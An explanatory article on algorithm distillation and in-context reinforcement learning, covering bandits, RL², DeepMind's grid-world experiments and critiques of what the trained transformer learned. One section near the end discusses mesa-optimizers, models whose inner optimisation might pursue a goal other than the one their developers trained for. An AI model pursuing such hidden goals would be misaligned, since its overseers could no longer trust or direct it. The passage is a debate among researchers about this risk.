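# Transformers trained on reinforcement-learning histories: algorithm distillation and decision-pretrained transformers

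## Background: learning a task without changing the weights

Algorithm distillation and the decision-pretrained transformer are two methods for training a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, so that it can later improve at an unfamiliar task without changing its internal parameters, or weights. Both draw on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes work at DeepMind that trained a transformer to predict the next action in another program's learning history. This history is the full record of the program's training on one task, from its early, clumsy attempts to its later, competent ones. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the decision-pretrained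 transformer, which learns to predict the best action in a given situation from a set of past interactions with the same task.

### Tasks, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of exchanges between an environment and an agent, the program that makes the decisions. At each time step, the agent receives the current state and picks an action, and the environment returns the next state and a number called the reward. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) give the example of a racing game in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The state includes the picture of the track and the car's speed, the actions are steering, accelerating and braking, and the reward is 1 for reaching the finish and 0 otherwise. One run of a task from start to end is called an episode.

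A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many algorithms multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor slightly below 1. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so reaching the reward sooner gives a higher return.

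A task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function. Changing any of these, for example by moving the goal to another corner of a room, makes a new task. Within a single task, an agent that receives the full state doesn't need memory. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, note that some optimal policy always depends on the current state alone. Memory becomes useful when the observation leaves something out, such as the location of the goal. The best action for the same observation then differs between tasks, and the agent has to work out from earlier actions and rewards which task it is in.

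### Learning in the weights and learning from context

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning trains an agent by changing these weights. After the agent acts for a while, the algorithm calculates how each weight affected the outcome and adjusts the weights slightly to make actions that brought more reward more likely.

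Three algorithms of this kind recur in the experiments. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs many copies of an agent in parallel and adjusts the policy according to whether actions did better or worse than a learned estimate. DQN (deep Q-network) learns to estimate the future return of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far a single update can move it. All three normally start from scratch on each new task, which takes a lot of experience. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that the best Atari agents of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of continuous play, while a human player had needed two hours.

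Learning from context does not change the network's weights. The network's input contains the current observation and a context, which is a sequence of past interactions with the same task. A transformer compares the items in its input with one another, so a reward from an earlier episode can change the next action. In online deployment, the context starts empty and fills up as the agent acts, while in offline deployment, the experimenter supplies a fixed set of past interactions. A context that spans more than one episode is called across-episode. Longer contexts require more compute, which grows with the square of the sequence length in a standard transformer.

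### Imitating recorded actions

Behaviour cloning trains a network to reproduce recorded actions. At each recorded step, the network assigns a probability to every possible action, and training reduces the negative logarithm of the recorded action's probability. A probability of 0.5 for that action gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The loss has no reward term, and computing it requires no interaction with the environment. Algorithm distillation and the decision-pretrained transformer both use this loss. They differ from plain cloning, and from each other, in what the context contains and which action is the target.

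Two earlier systems applied transformers to recorded behaviour. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, added the sum of future rewards, called the return, to each step of the input. At test time the user enters a high desired return, and the network produces actions like those that went with high returns in the data. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a single transformer, Gato, on 604 tasks, and by default gave it a successful demonstration of the desired control task before each test.

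Neither Decision Transformer nor Gato improved through trial and error, which Laskin and colleagues attribute to short contexts and to training data that didn't show learning progress. Decision Transformer did train on the records of a learning agent, but its context covered only 30 time steps in most of the Atari games (50 in Pong), while an Atari episode can last thousands. Gato's context of 1,024 tokens was usually too short to hold a full episode, and its training data came from episodes with at least 80% of the expert's return, which left out most of the learning.

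### Bandits, regret and exploration

The multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is the simplest setting in which an agent has to explore. It has no changing state, only several actions, or arms, each with its own unknown probability distribution over rewards. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and receives a reward of 1 for a click. The visitor's response doesn't reveal whether they would have clicked on another headline, so the site must sometimes try headlines that look worse.

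Regret is the expected reward lost by not knowing the best arm from the start. In each round it equals the best arm's mean reward minus the chosen arm's, and cumulative regret is the sum over all rounds. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses an example with three arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Pulling the first arm 70 times, the second 20 times and the third 10 times gives a cumulative regret of 20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.2 = 4.

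A greedy algorithm, which always takes the arm with the highest current estimate, can do much worse. If the third arm pays out on the first two pulls, its estimate rises above the 0.5 assigned to untried arms, and the algorithm may never switch. If it never does, it loses 0.2 per round, or 200 over a thousand rounds. In tasks with longer episodes, regret is defined in the same way, with policies in place of arms. It is the sum, over episodes, of the gap between the expected return of the best policy and that of the policy in use.

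Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms avoid the trap by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's score. In the version Duan and colleagues tested, the score is the arm's average reward plus c√(2 ln t / n), where t is the current round, n is the number of times the algorithm has pulled that arm, and c is an adjustable constant. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reward. In each round it draws one rate at random from each arm's distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The chance of choosing an arm therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that the arm is the best.

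Russo and colleagues compare the choices in a case with plenty of evidence on two arms and little on a third. The UCB scores in the table use the formula above with c = 1.

| Arm | Pulls | Successes | Average | UCB score | Chance under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.52 | about 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 2.14 | 0.18 |

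The greedy algorithm chooses arm 1 and will probably never learn more about arm 3. UCB chooses arm 3, and if that arm keeps giving a reward 40% of the time, it needs nearly 150 pulls in total before its score drops below arm 1's. Thompson sampling chooses arm 3 in about one round out of five. UCB and Thompson sampling both pass over arm 2, which has the same average reward as arm 3 but has been pulled two hundred times as often.

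Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling to tasks with states. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws one complete task from its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that task until the episode ends, and then updates the beliefs. In a room with a hidden goal, this means picking a square that could still hold the goal and walking there. Lee and colleagues note that the method has good theoretical guarantees on regret, but that maintaining exact beliefs usually takes too much computation.

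### Meta-reinforcement learning and RL²

Researchers designed UCB and Thompson sampling by hand. Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns the next one quickly, and in RL² this training produces the learning procedure. Duan and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. For each trial, they drew a task at random and let the agent play several episodes of it. The network received the observation, the last action, the last reward and a signal for the end of an episode. Its memory carried over between episodes of the same task and was reset for each new task.

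A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights to maximise total reward over the whole trial. Spending the first episode searching can increase that total if it leads to more reward in later episodes. After training, the weights can stay fixed, and any further adaptation takes place in the network's memory.

On new bandit problems with 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² collected an average reward of 83.5, compared with 82.4 for UCB, 76.7 for Thompson sampling and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, less than the 463.7 for the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal for a closely related version of the problem. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate recorded runs of the Gittins method, and it performed as well as that method. The shortfall therefore came from the reinforcement-learning step, not the network's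 capacity. The test is also a small precedent for algorithm distillation, which came six years later, because the network acquired a learning strategy by copying its actions.

RL² also worked in mazes that the agent viewed in the first person. In small mazes generated separately from the training set, the average successful path to the target fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. Training had covered only two episodes per maze, and paths in episodes three to five were slightly longer, at 43 to 44 steps. The agent sometimes failed to use what it had found and searched for the target again. RL² needs live access to the training tasks, whereas the two newer methods train their transformers on stored data. Experimenters have used RL² mainly as a baseline for evaluating those methods.

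### Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door

Much of the evidence comes from two small grid worlds. In Laskin and colleagues' version of Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid in which one square is the goal. It observes only its own coordinates. At each step, it can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. Every episode starts at the centre and lasts 20 steps. Each step spent on the goal earns a reward of 1, so an agent that has located the goal should go straight there and stay.

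In twenty steps the agent can reach at most a quarter of the other 80 squares, so it can't search the whole room in one episode and has to remember where it has already looked. The hard version has 17 × 17 squares and gives a reward of 1 only once per episode.

Dark Key-to-Door also uses a 9 × 9 grid, but the agent must first find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each gives a reward of 1 only once, so the highest possible return is 2. Episodes last 50 steps and begin at a random square. The key and the door can each be in any of the 81 squares, so there are 6,561 possible tasks, enough to train on some and test on many others.

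The rules of Dark Room vary between papers. Lee and colleagues used a room of 10 × 10 squares with episodes of 100 steps, trained on 80 goal positions and kept 20 for testing. Returns from the two versions are not comparable because an agent in the larger room can spend far more steps on the goal.

### What counts as in-context improvement

Reward can rise from episode to episode for several reasons, so experiments have to rule out the alternatives before counting the rise as in-context improvement. The weights must stay fixed during the test, because otherwise ordinary training could explain the gain. The test tasks must also be held out from the training data, because otherwise the network might have memorised the solutions.

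The first observation must also not reveal the task. An Atari screen shows which game is running, so a network can play well from the first frame using a policy stored in its weights. In the original Dark Room, every episode starts at the same coordinates, regardless of where the goal is. An agent with fixed weights and no memory of earlier episodes would do no better on average in its tenth episode than in its first.

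Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar standard in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, leaving out Decision Transformer and many related methods because they do not show such improvement. A network that meets the standard may run something like a general learning algorithm, or it may only recognise which training task the new one resembles and act as if it were in that task. Moeini and colleagues mention the second possibility as one explanation for why early meta-reinforcement learning did well only on tasks close to its training set.

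## Algorithm distillation: the DeepMind experiments of 2022

Whether a learning agent explores, repeats a success or corrects a mistake depends on what has happened so far. Laskin and colleagues therefore define a learning algorithm in nearly the same terms as a policy, except that it takes in a history long enough to include changes in the agent's behaviour, as well as the current observation. If a transformer can imitate a policy from recorded actions, it should also be able to imitate a learning algorithm, as long as the recordings include the learning. They published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023, a year after the preprint.

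### From learning histories to a trained transformer

The procedure begins with ordinary reinforcement learning. The experimenters draw many tasks at random from a training set, train a separate agent on each until its policy stops improving, and save every observation, action and reward in order. The source algorithm can in principle be any reinforcement-learning algorithm. Laskin and colleagues used UCB for bandits, A3C for the grid worlds and a version of DQN for a three-dimensional maze.

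They then train a single transformer on all the histories. For each training example, they cut out a random stretch of consecutive steps that covers several episodes of one task. The transformer predicts every action in the stretch from the steps before it and the current observation. Training on short stretches instead of whole histories keeps the computation manageable. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

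L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

Here θ stands for the transformer's weights, n for the task and t for the time step. At step t, the source agent receives observation oₜ and takes action aₜ. The history hₜ₋₁ contains the observations, actions and rewards through step t − 1, though in practice it includes only those that fall within the stretch. P_θ is the probability the transformer gives to the recorded action.

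At test time, the context starts empty. The program draws each action from the transformer's probabilities and adds the resulting step to the context. Once the context is full, each new step pushes out the oldest one. Unlike with Gato, the user doesn't supply a demonstration, and unlike with Decision Transformer, the user doesn't supply a desired return. The input includes rewards but no instruction to maximise them.

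### Why imitating a learner can produce improvement

The source agent's policy improves over its history, so a transformer that only copied the average behaviour in its context would lag slightly behind the recorded actions. To predict those actions accurately, a transformer has to infer from the context both the agent's current policy and how that policy is about to change. Laskin and colleagues call this a policy improvement operator, a rule that takes the behaviour in the context and returns a better version of it.

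Anticipating the source agent's improvement lowers the transformer's loss by an amount that grows roughly with the square of the improvement. Suppose the agent moved towards the goal 50% of the time in the episodes in the context, and does so 60% of the time in the next one. A transformer that keeps predicting 50% has an average loss of 0.693 per step, while one that predicts 60% has a loss of 0.673, a difference of 0.02. If the agent had improved by only one percentage point, the difference would be about 0.0002. With a slow learner and a short context, the transformer can therefore reduce its loss very little by doing anything except copying the behaviour in the context. The contexts have to span enough learning for the change to show.

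When improvement occurs, it can compound at test time. The transformer acts slightly better than the behaviour in its context, the better episode enters the context, and the transformer bases its next prediction on the updated context. Reward can therefore rise over hundreds of episodes even though the context holds only a few.

*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) instead describes the model as implicitly inferring the task from the history and then acting as the source algorithm would on that task. The two descriptions are compatible because a few episodes leave out most of what the source agent had experienced, so the transformer has to estimate which task the agent was working on and how far it had progressed.

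Training on random stretches also affects how the agent behaves at the start of a test. The first action in a training stretch has no steps before it, and the stretch can come from any task and any stage of learning, so an empty context doesn't indicate that the agent is a beginner. The best prediction is a mixture of what novices and experts did across all the training tasks. In a room with a hidden goal, this mixture spreads the agent's moves over many directions, which is a crude form of exploration.

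### A bandit with the reward pattern reversed

The simplest experiment used a bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls, one of the settings in which Duan and colleagues had tested RL². Laskin and colleagues ran UCB on a set of training problems and trained the transformer on the resulting histories. In training, the odd-numbered arms were more likely to give rewards 95% of the time. The test problems reversed this pattern, favouring the even-numbered arms.

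The researchers compared algorithm distillation with RL² and expert distillation, scaling the scores so that random choice scored 0 and UCB scored 1. On new problems with the original pattern, algorithm distillation and RL² both learned reliably, and expert distillation did somewhat better than random choice. On the reversed problems, only algorithm distillation still learned well, and its score came close to UCB's.

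The source algorithm probably explains much of this result. UCB's formula ignores an arm's position, so UCB treats odd and even arms alike in the histories that algorithm distillation imitates, even when the odd ones usually win. RL² training, by contrast, rewards a preference for odd arms, which becomes a handicap when the pattern changes.

The reversal is also a fairly mild change. Even-numbered arms had the advantage in a small part of the training data, so the test changed how often each case came up without introducing an entirely new one. The numbers of arms and pulls also stayed the same.

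### Grid worlds and the Watermaze

For the larger experiments, Laskin and colleagues looked for environments with many possible tasks, observations that don't reveal the task, and episodes short enough for several to fit into a transformer's context. These conditions ruled out Atari and the common control tasks in OpenAI Gym. The team chose Dark Room, its hard version, Dark Key-to-Door and the Watermaze.

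The Watermaze is a three-dimensional environment in DeepMind Lab, modelled on a test in which a rodent swims around a pool to find a submerged platform. The agent starts in the middle and looks for a hidden platform, which rises once the agent finds it. Reaching the platform gives a reward of 1. The platform can be anywhere in a continuous space, so the number of tasks is infinite. Each observation is a first-person colour image of 72 × 96 pixels, and the eight actions combine moving and turning. Coloured patterns on the walls serve as landmarks.

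The comparison with expert distillation isolates the effect of the training data. Expert distillation used the same transformer, loss and across-episode context as algorithm distillation, but its data came only from agents that had finished learning. Laskin and colleagues did not run Decision Transformer as a separate baseline. They argued that its short context would make it weaker than expert distillation in these environments.

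RL² served as an approximate upper limit. It used a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) and trained for a billion steps. The last comparison was with the source algorithm, starting from scratch on each test task.

Laskin and colleagues trained five transformers per environment from different random starting points and tested each on 20 randomly drawn tasks. The table gives the design and algorithm distillation's final performance.

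| Environment | Source algorithm | Learning histories | Steps per episode | Test episodes | Final return compared with RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room (both versions) | A3C, 100 actors | 2,000 | 20 | 1,000 | about equal |
| Dark Key-to-Door | A3C, 100 actors | 2,000 | 50 | 1,000 | about equal |
| Watermaze | DQN, 16 actors | 4,000 | 50 | 160 | within 13% |

Models trained with algorithm distillation improved over successive episodes in all four environments. In standard Dark Room, the model received only the reward for each step, with no running total, yet it came to maximise total reward. In the hard version, the model still searched and returned to goals it had found in earlier episodes, even though nearly all rewards in its context were zero.

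Expert distillation stayed flat or got worse in both versions of Dark Room and in the Watermaze. Experts go straight to the goal, so a model trained on their records has no examples of how to search for an unknown goal. Expert distillation improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, which Laskin and colleagues attribute to random starting squares that sometimes put the agent next to the key.

The two methods differed only in their training data, so the difference in their results shows that the data matter, but not which feature of the data is responsible. Learning histories contain gradual improvement, but also exploration, failed episodes and recoveries from failure, and expert records lack all of these. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that in Dark Room a simple rule of returning to the last rewarded square could produce the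 same results.

Dark Key-to-Door is a better test of generalisation than Dark Room. Fewer than 2,000 of its 6,561 tasks appeared in training, and the model came close to the best possible return on tasks that were mostly new. The test tasks were not strictly separated from the training tasks. If they were drawn evenly from the full set, about 70% of them would be new. Dark Room has only 81 possible goals, and its 2,000 histories cover each training goal about 25 times or more on average.

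### Starting from a demonstration

Before the model began to act on held-out Dark Room tasks, Laskin and colleagues filled its context with a recording of the source algorithm on those tasks. The recordings came from different stages of the algorithm's learning, from nearly random to nearly expert. Expert distillation improved slightly on the recorded policy and then stayed at about that level. Algorithm distillation improved on every recorded policy until it was optimal or nearly so, and it got there faster when the recorded policy was better.

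This experiment is a fairer test of expert distillation than the main one, because a context filled with good behaviour is closer to its training data. Its failure to improve on a mediocre recording is therefore stronger evidence of its limits than its failure to explore without one. The source algorithm, A3C, cannot use a recording in a comparable way, because it begins each new task with untrained weights.

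### How much context the method needs

Laskin and colleagues trained several models that differed only in context length. Models with a context of two to four episodes learned to reach near-optimal returns. The shortest context that produced any sign of improvement was about one episode long. At the start of a new episode, a context of that length still holds most of the previous episode, so the model can carry over some information. By the end of the new episode, the older steps have dropped out.

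Laskin and colleagues describe this experiment inconsistently, naming Dark Room in the main text and Dark Key-to-Door in the figure's caption. Four episodes would be 80 steps in Dark Room and 200 in Dark Key-to-Door. The caption supports 200 steps, as does an appendix in which the context fills up after 200 steps of an environment with 50-step episodes. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, also give the finding as two to four episodes, or 200 steps.

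With a context this short, the model never has access to more than about the latest four episodes in a test of 1,000. It can't keep a list of all the squares it has ruled out, and if several episodes pass without a reward, it loses all record of a goal it found earlier. To retain the goal's location, the model has to keep returning there, because each successful episode puts the location back into the context.

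Laskin and colleagues also plotted which earlier steps the transformer gave the most weight when it predicted an action. In five separately trained models, the weight was spread over several episodes, both when the context had just filled up and after 38 episodes. The plots confirm that the models used information from earlier episodes, but don't show what the models computed from it.

The main limitation that Laskin and colleagues acknowledge is that the model needs several episodes in its context, and most environments of practical interest have long episodes. Four episodes of 2,000 steps each would be 40 times as long as a 200-step context. The attention computation grows with the square of the length, so it would increase 1,600-fold.

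### How many training tasks the method needs

In another experiment, Laskin and colleagues varied the number of Dark Key-to-Door tasks in the training data and tested all the models on the same held-out tasks for 300 episodes.

| Training tasks | Share of all 6,561 tasks | Result on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 or 18 | up to 0.3% | no in-context improvement |
| 37, 75 or 151 | 0.6% to 2.3% | some improvement, low returns |
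| 1,212 or 2,424 | 18% or 37% | best results |

This is stronger evidence of generalisation than the main result in the same environment, because the test tasks stayed the same while the training set grew. Stored solutions to the training tasks would not have helped a model on the test tasks. With 18 training tasks, storing solutions is probably the easier way to reduce the loss, since the model can identify each task from a few steps and reproduce what the source agent did. Once there are more than a thousand, a rule that works for any key and door is more efficient.

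The method therefore needs a training set that covers a sizeable part of the task space, at least in this environment. Each additional task requires a complete run of the source algorithm, so the number of tasks largely determines how much computation it takes to generate the data.

### Model size, regularisation and architecture

The transformers were very small, with about 1.1 million weights in their layers. Each had four layers with four attention heads, an embedding size of 64 and a feed-forward size of 2,048. In Dark Key-to-Door, Laskin and colleagues found in-context improvement at every model size they tried. More layers and larger embeddings brought the returns closer to the optimum, and more attention heads also helped, but less.

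Laskin and colleagues hid some of the input tokens at random during training to reduce overfitting. Hiding 30% to 50% of them gave the best results in Dark Key-to-Door. They used 30% for most experiments and 50% for hard Dark Room.

In hard Dark Room, the researchers also used label smoothing, which shifts some of the training target's probability from the recorded action to the others. With five actions and a smoothing value of 0.2, the recorded action gets a probability of 0.84 and each of the others gets 0.04. Up to a point, more smoothing improved in-context learning. One plausible reason is that it keeps the model from becoming too certain of its next move, so the model continues exploring in a room where rewards are rare. The need for smoothing suggests that imitation alone transferred the source algorithm's exploration less reliably in the larger room.

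Algorithm distillation did not require a transformer. Laskin and colleagues tuned an LSTM and trained it on the same Dark Key-to-Door histories, and it also improved in context. The transformer consistently did better over 300 episodes, so they used it in their other experiments.

For RL², by contrast, the LSTM was the better choice. A transformer version reached a similar final level in Dark Room, but its training was less stable, and it generally had no advantage over the LSTM on the bandit. Transformers are thus easier to train with an imitation loss on stored data than with reinforcement learning, at least in these small environments. This is a practical argument for algorithm distillation, regardless of how its returns compare with those of RL².

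### Data efficiency compared with the source

Laskin and colleagues report that algorithm distillation produces a more data-efficient algorithm than the one it imitates. In the four main environments, the transformer reached high returns on a new task in far fewer steps than A3C or DQN. The result is puzzling at first, because a perfect imitator should learn as slowly as its source. A commenter on *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* asked why the model was so bad at imitating the slow early stages of learning.

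Much of the answer lies in how the source algorithms collect data. In the grid worlds, A3C ran 100 parallel copies of the agent, called actors, which all updated the same weights. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced A3C, reports that the actors tend to explore different parts of the environment, which makes learning more stable, and that training time falls roughly in proportion to the number of actors. The total amount of experience remains large.

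Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's history separately. If A3C needs a million steps to learn a task with 100 actors, each actor takes only 10,000 steps, and its history covers the whole progression from beginner to expert. A transformer that reproduces this history at the same pace needs one hundredth as many steps as A3C. For the Watermaze, which used 16 actors, the reduction is by a factor of 16. Laskin and colleagues describe the gain as a by-product of turning an algorithm with many streams of experience into one with a single stream.

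They then tested whether the transformer would still learn faster than its source when the source had only one actor. They trained single-actor A3C on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept every tenth episode, leaving 200 per task. The transformer trained on these shortened histories again learned much faster than its source. Consecutive episodes in a shortened history are separated by ten episodes' worth of improvement, and the transformer imitates this faster pace. By the earlier calculation, making the change between episodes ten times as large also makes its effect on the loss about a hundred times as large.

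Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, attribute the gain to the same two causes, skipped learning steps and separate histories from several actors. How fast the resulting model learns therefore depends partly on how the data is prepared.

Even so, the way experience is counted explains only part of the gain. The recorded actor improved with the help of experience missing from its own record, either from 99 other actors or from the nine out of ten episodes that were omitted. On a new task, the transformer has to achieve a similar improvement from a fraction of that evidence, and it can do so only because it was trained on many related tasks. In Dark Key-to-Door, for example, A3C has to learn to return to a rewarded square through many small weight updates, while the transformer's training data already contains thousands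 of histories that show this pattern.

The histories can be shortened only so far. Beaussant and Mounsif, who applied the method to simulated robots, treat the interval between kept episodes as a setting that needs tuning. If the interval is too large, the histories become sparse and in-context learning unstable. If it is too small, training takes much more computation and the resulting model may learn more slowly. They kept every fourth, eighth or tenth episode, depending on the environment.

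Imitation also preserves some of the source algorithm's slowness. Son and colleagues point out that algorithms such as PPO are designed to avoid abrupt changes, so an agent may repeat poor actions for several updates after it has found better ones. A transformer trained on the agent's history learns to do the same. To address this, they trained the transformer to predict rewards and next observations as well, so that it could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. This planning method outperformed plain algorithm distillation in the grid worlds and in simulated robot-arm tasks.

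The comparison with the source algorithm counts only steps taken on the new task. Generating the training histories for the single-actor experiment took 2,048 runs of 2,000 episodes with 50 steps each, or about 205 million steps. If the transformer needed 200 episodes for a task that takes A3C 2,000, it would save 1,800 episodes per task and offset the episodes used to generate the histories after about 2,300 new tasks. The approach makes sense when many similar tasks are expected or when the histories already exist. Beaussant and Mounsif caution that it may not suit applications in which running the source algorithm takes too many resources.

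The source algorithm also reached a slightly higher final return. It trains a separate set of weights at length for each task, whereas algorithm distillation uses one set of weights for all tasks.

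## What the Dark Room model learned: a reinforcement-learning algorithm or a shortcut

The 2022 experiments drew attention outside reinforcement learning because some readers saw the transformer as a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process. AI safety researchers worry about such models because the inner process might pursue a different goal from the one the developers trained for. A transformer that had learned to run a general reinforcement-learning algorithm would be a clear case, because it would search for reward on every new task despite being trained only to predict actions.

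One commenter on LessWrong called the model a proof of concept for a powerful mesa-optimizer. Another argued that models that imitate agents can learn to behave like agents, but that this is no evidence that models trained for other purposes will suddenly develop an agent inside them. The training method favours this narrower reading, because a model that acquires the rule for improving has learned what its data showed. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Linear Attention* that the training targets in algorithm distillation already contain this rule.

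### Sam Marks's objection

The 81 Dark Room tasks differ only in the position of the goal, so a single reward is enough to identify the task. Sam Marks, who wrote the LessWrong critique of the experiments, was impressed at first but changed his mind after a closer reading. He thought many people wrongly imagined a transformer that trained on a range of Atari games and then learned a new one.

Marks suspected that the model had learned little more than a simple rule. If the context contains an episode that ended with a reward, the model goes to where that episode ended, and otherwise it moves more or less at random. He allowed for a few refinements, such as trying another part of the room after a failed episode, or acting less competently when the context resembles early training. A model with this rule could repeatedly find a fixed spot in a grid, but it would be useless for anything else.

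He also said he would change his mind if a model trained on Dark Room could learn a clearly different task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. He would count that as strong evidence of a general algorithm. The Dark Key-to-Door results do not meet this condition, because Laskin and colleagues tested key-and-door tasks on a model trained on key-and-door histories. Passing the test would be more informative than failing it, because the training loss does not constrain what a model does in situations that never occur in its data. Even a model that imitated A3C perfectly within Dark Room could fail outside it.

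One commenter thought the model might have learned a simple rule and still have distilled part of the algorithm, and expected later work to try harder tasks. Marks answered that a learner restricted to its last few episodes can succeed only when one success is enough to work out perfect play. In a large environment with random outcomes, such a learner would lose the observations it needs to estimate the effects of its actions. He expected in-context reinforcement learning to contribute very little to AI capabilities compared with ordinary training, and repeated this forecast when someone later asked whether longer context windows had changed his view.

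Another commenter found neither outcome surprising, since generative models can simulate agents that carry out tasks, and a crude reinforcement learner is one more such agent. A third pointed to the larger, image-based Watermaze, where Marks thought the same rule would work. Recognising the place from images makes perception harder, but a model that can do so still only needs to return to where it last succeeded.

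### What a perfect imitator would compute

The training loss determines what an ideal model would do. Suppose the source agents moved left in 70% of the training examples that share a particular context. The loss is lowest if the model gives "left" a probability of 70% in that context. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* breaks this probability down by task:

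P(a | h) = Σ_M P(M | h) · P(a | h, M)

Here h is the context together with the current observation, a is an action and M is a task. P(a | h, M) is the probability that the source algorithm takes the action in that context when it is working on task M. The weight P(M | h) is the probability of the task given the context, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(M | h) = ρ(M) · P(h | M) / Σ_M′ ρ(M′) · P(h | M′)

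In this formula, ρ(M) is the share of training histories that come from task M, and P(h | M) is the probability that the source produces the context h on that task. The ideal model therefore averages the source's behaviour over all possible tasks, giving the most weight to those that fit the context best. The 2026 paper calls this posterior sampling, but in the usual form of posterior sampling the agent acts optimally for the task it draws. Here it acts as the source algorithm would, even if that algorithm performs poorly.

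In Dark Room, if all 81 goals are equally common, each has a weight of 1/81 when the context is empty. Suppose half of the training examples come from beginners, who pick one of the five actions at random, and half from experts, who take a shortest path to the goal. From the centre, 4 goals lie straight along each of the four directions, 16 lie in each diagonal quarter, and 1 is the centre itself. If experts choose evenly between two equally short routes, they start in any given direction in 20 of 81 cases, or 25%, and stay put in 1%. Averaging these figures with the beginners' 20% for every action gives 22% for each direction and 11% for staying.

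Now suppose the agent moves at random for an episode, visits 20 different squares and finds nothing. None of those squares can be the goal, so each of the other 61 has a probability of 1/61. The context also shows that the agent is no expert, since an expert would have collected a reward. But beginners move at random wherever the goal is, so the new probabilities don't change the predicted action. The ideal model keeps moving at random instead of searching the remaining squares systematically. This matches Marks's guess that the model explores by imitating an incompetent agent.

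The first reward shows where the goal is, so the rewarded square gets a weight of 1 and the sum shrinks to a single term. The ideal model may still not go back to that square, because it does what source agents usually did after a first success, and A3C changes its policy only slightly with each update. Suppose 90% of the training examples with such a context came from beginners that stepped towards the goal half of the time, and 10% came from agents that always did. The ideal model then steps towards the goal with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55%. Marks's rule would step towards it every time, which would collect more reward but predict the training data less accurately.

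### Why a perfect imitator can be slow or fast

If the context contained everything the source agent had experienced, knowing the task would not improve the prediction. The source agent knows nothing about the goal beyond its own experience, so P(a | h, M) would be the same for every task. The average over tasks would then equal the source algorithm, and a perfect imitator would learn as slowly as the source agent.

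The DeepMind models were faster partly because their training histories either left out other actors' experience or skipped episodes. The short context may be another reason, because it hides how long the agent has been learning. Four successful episodes in a row look like the work of an agent near the end of training, even if the model achieved them by luck soon after it started. The best prediction is then expert behaviour, so the model can skip the slow middle of the source's training.

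This also helps explain why the model imitated a slow learner so badly. The commenter who raised that question suggested that repeating a successful run might be such an easy rule that the model mostly follows it, or that the experimenters might have sampled actions in a way that favoured the most probable ones, which would make the behaviour look more expert. Laskin and colleagues describe sampling from the model's predictions, which counts against the second suggestion. The first fits with the effect of a short context, since both make the model repeat recent successes.

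### Two accounts of expert distillation

Marks also had to explain why expert distillation failed in Dark Room even though its context, too, covered several episodes. He argued that rewards carry almost no information in expert data. Every episode ends in success, so the model never has to respond differently to a reward and to its absence. He guessed that the model picks some goal from its training data and keeps going there, even though it never receives a reward. Laskin and colleagues instead blamed the lack of exploration in expert data.

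The formula for the ideal model connects the two accounts. In expert data, the agent's own moves reveal the goal. If the experts never make a mistake, a first step to the left rules out the 45 goals in the centre column and the right half of the room. In a test, the model may have taken that step by chance, but it would still treat it as evidence and continue towards some goal on the left. When it arrives and finds no reward, its situation has zero probability under every training task. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, and the training loss no longer determines what the model should do.

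This reasoning also fits the experiment in which the researchers filled the context with recordings of the source algorithm. A model that has learned to repeat the movements in its context, regardless of reward, would perform at roughly the level of the recorded policy, as expert distillation did. In learning histories, by contrast, the source algorithm's early moves give little information about where the goal is, and its behaviour after a reward differs from its behaviour after a failure.

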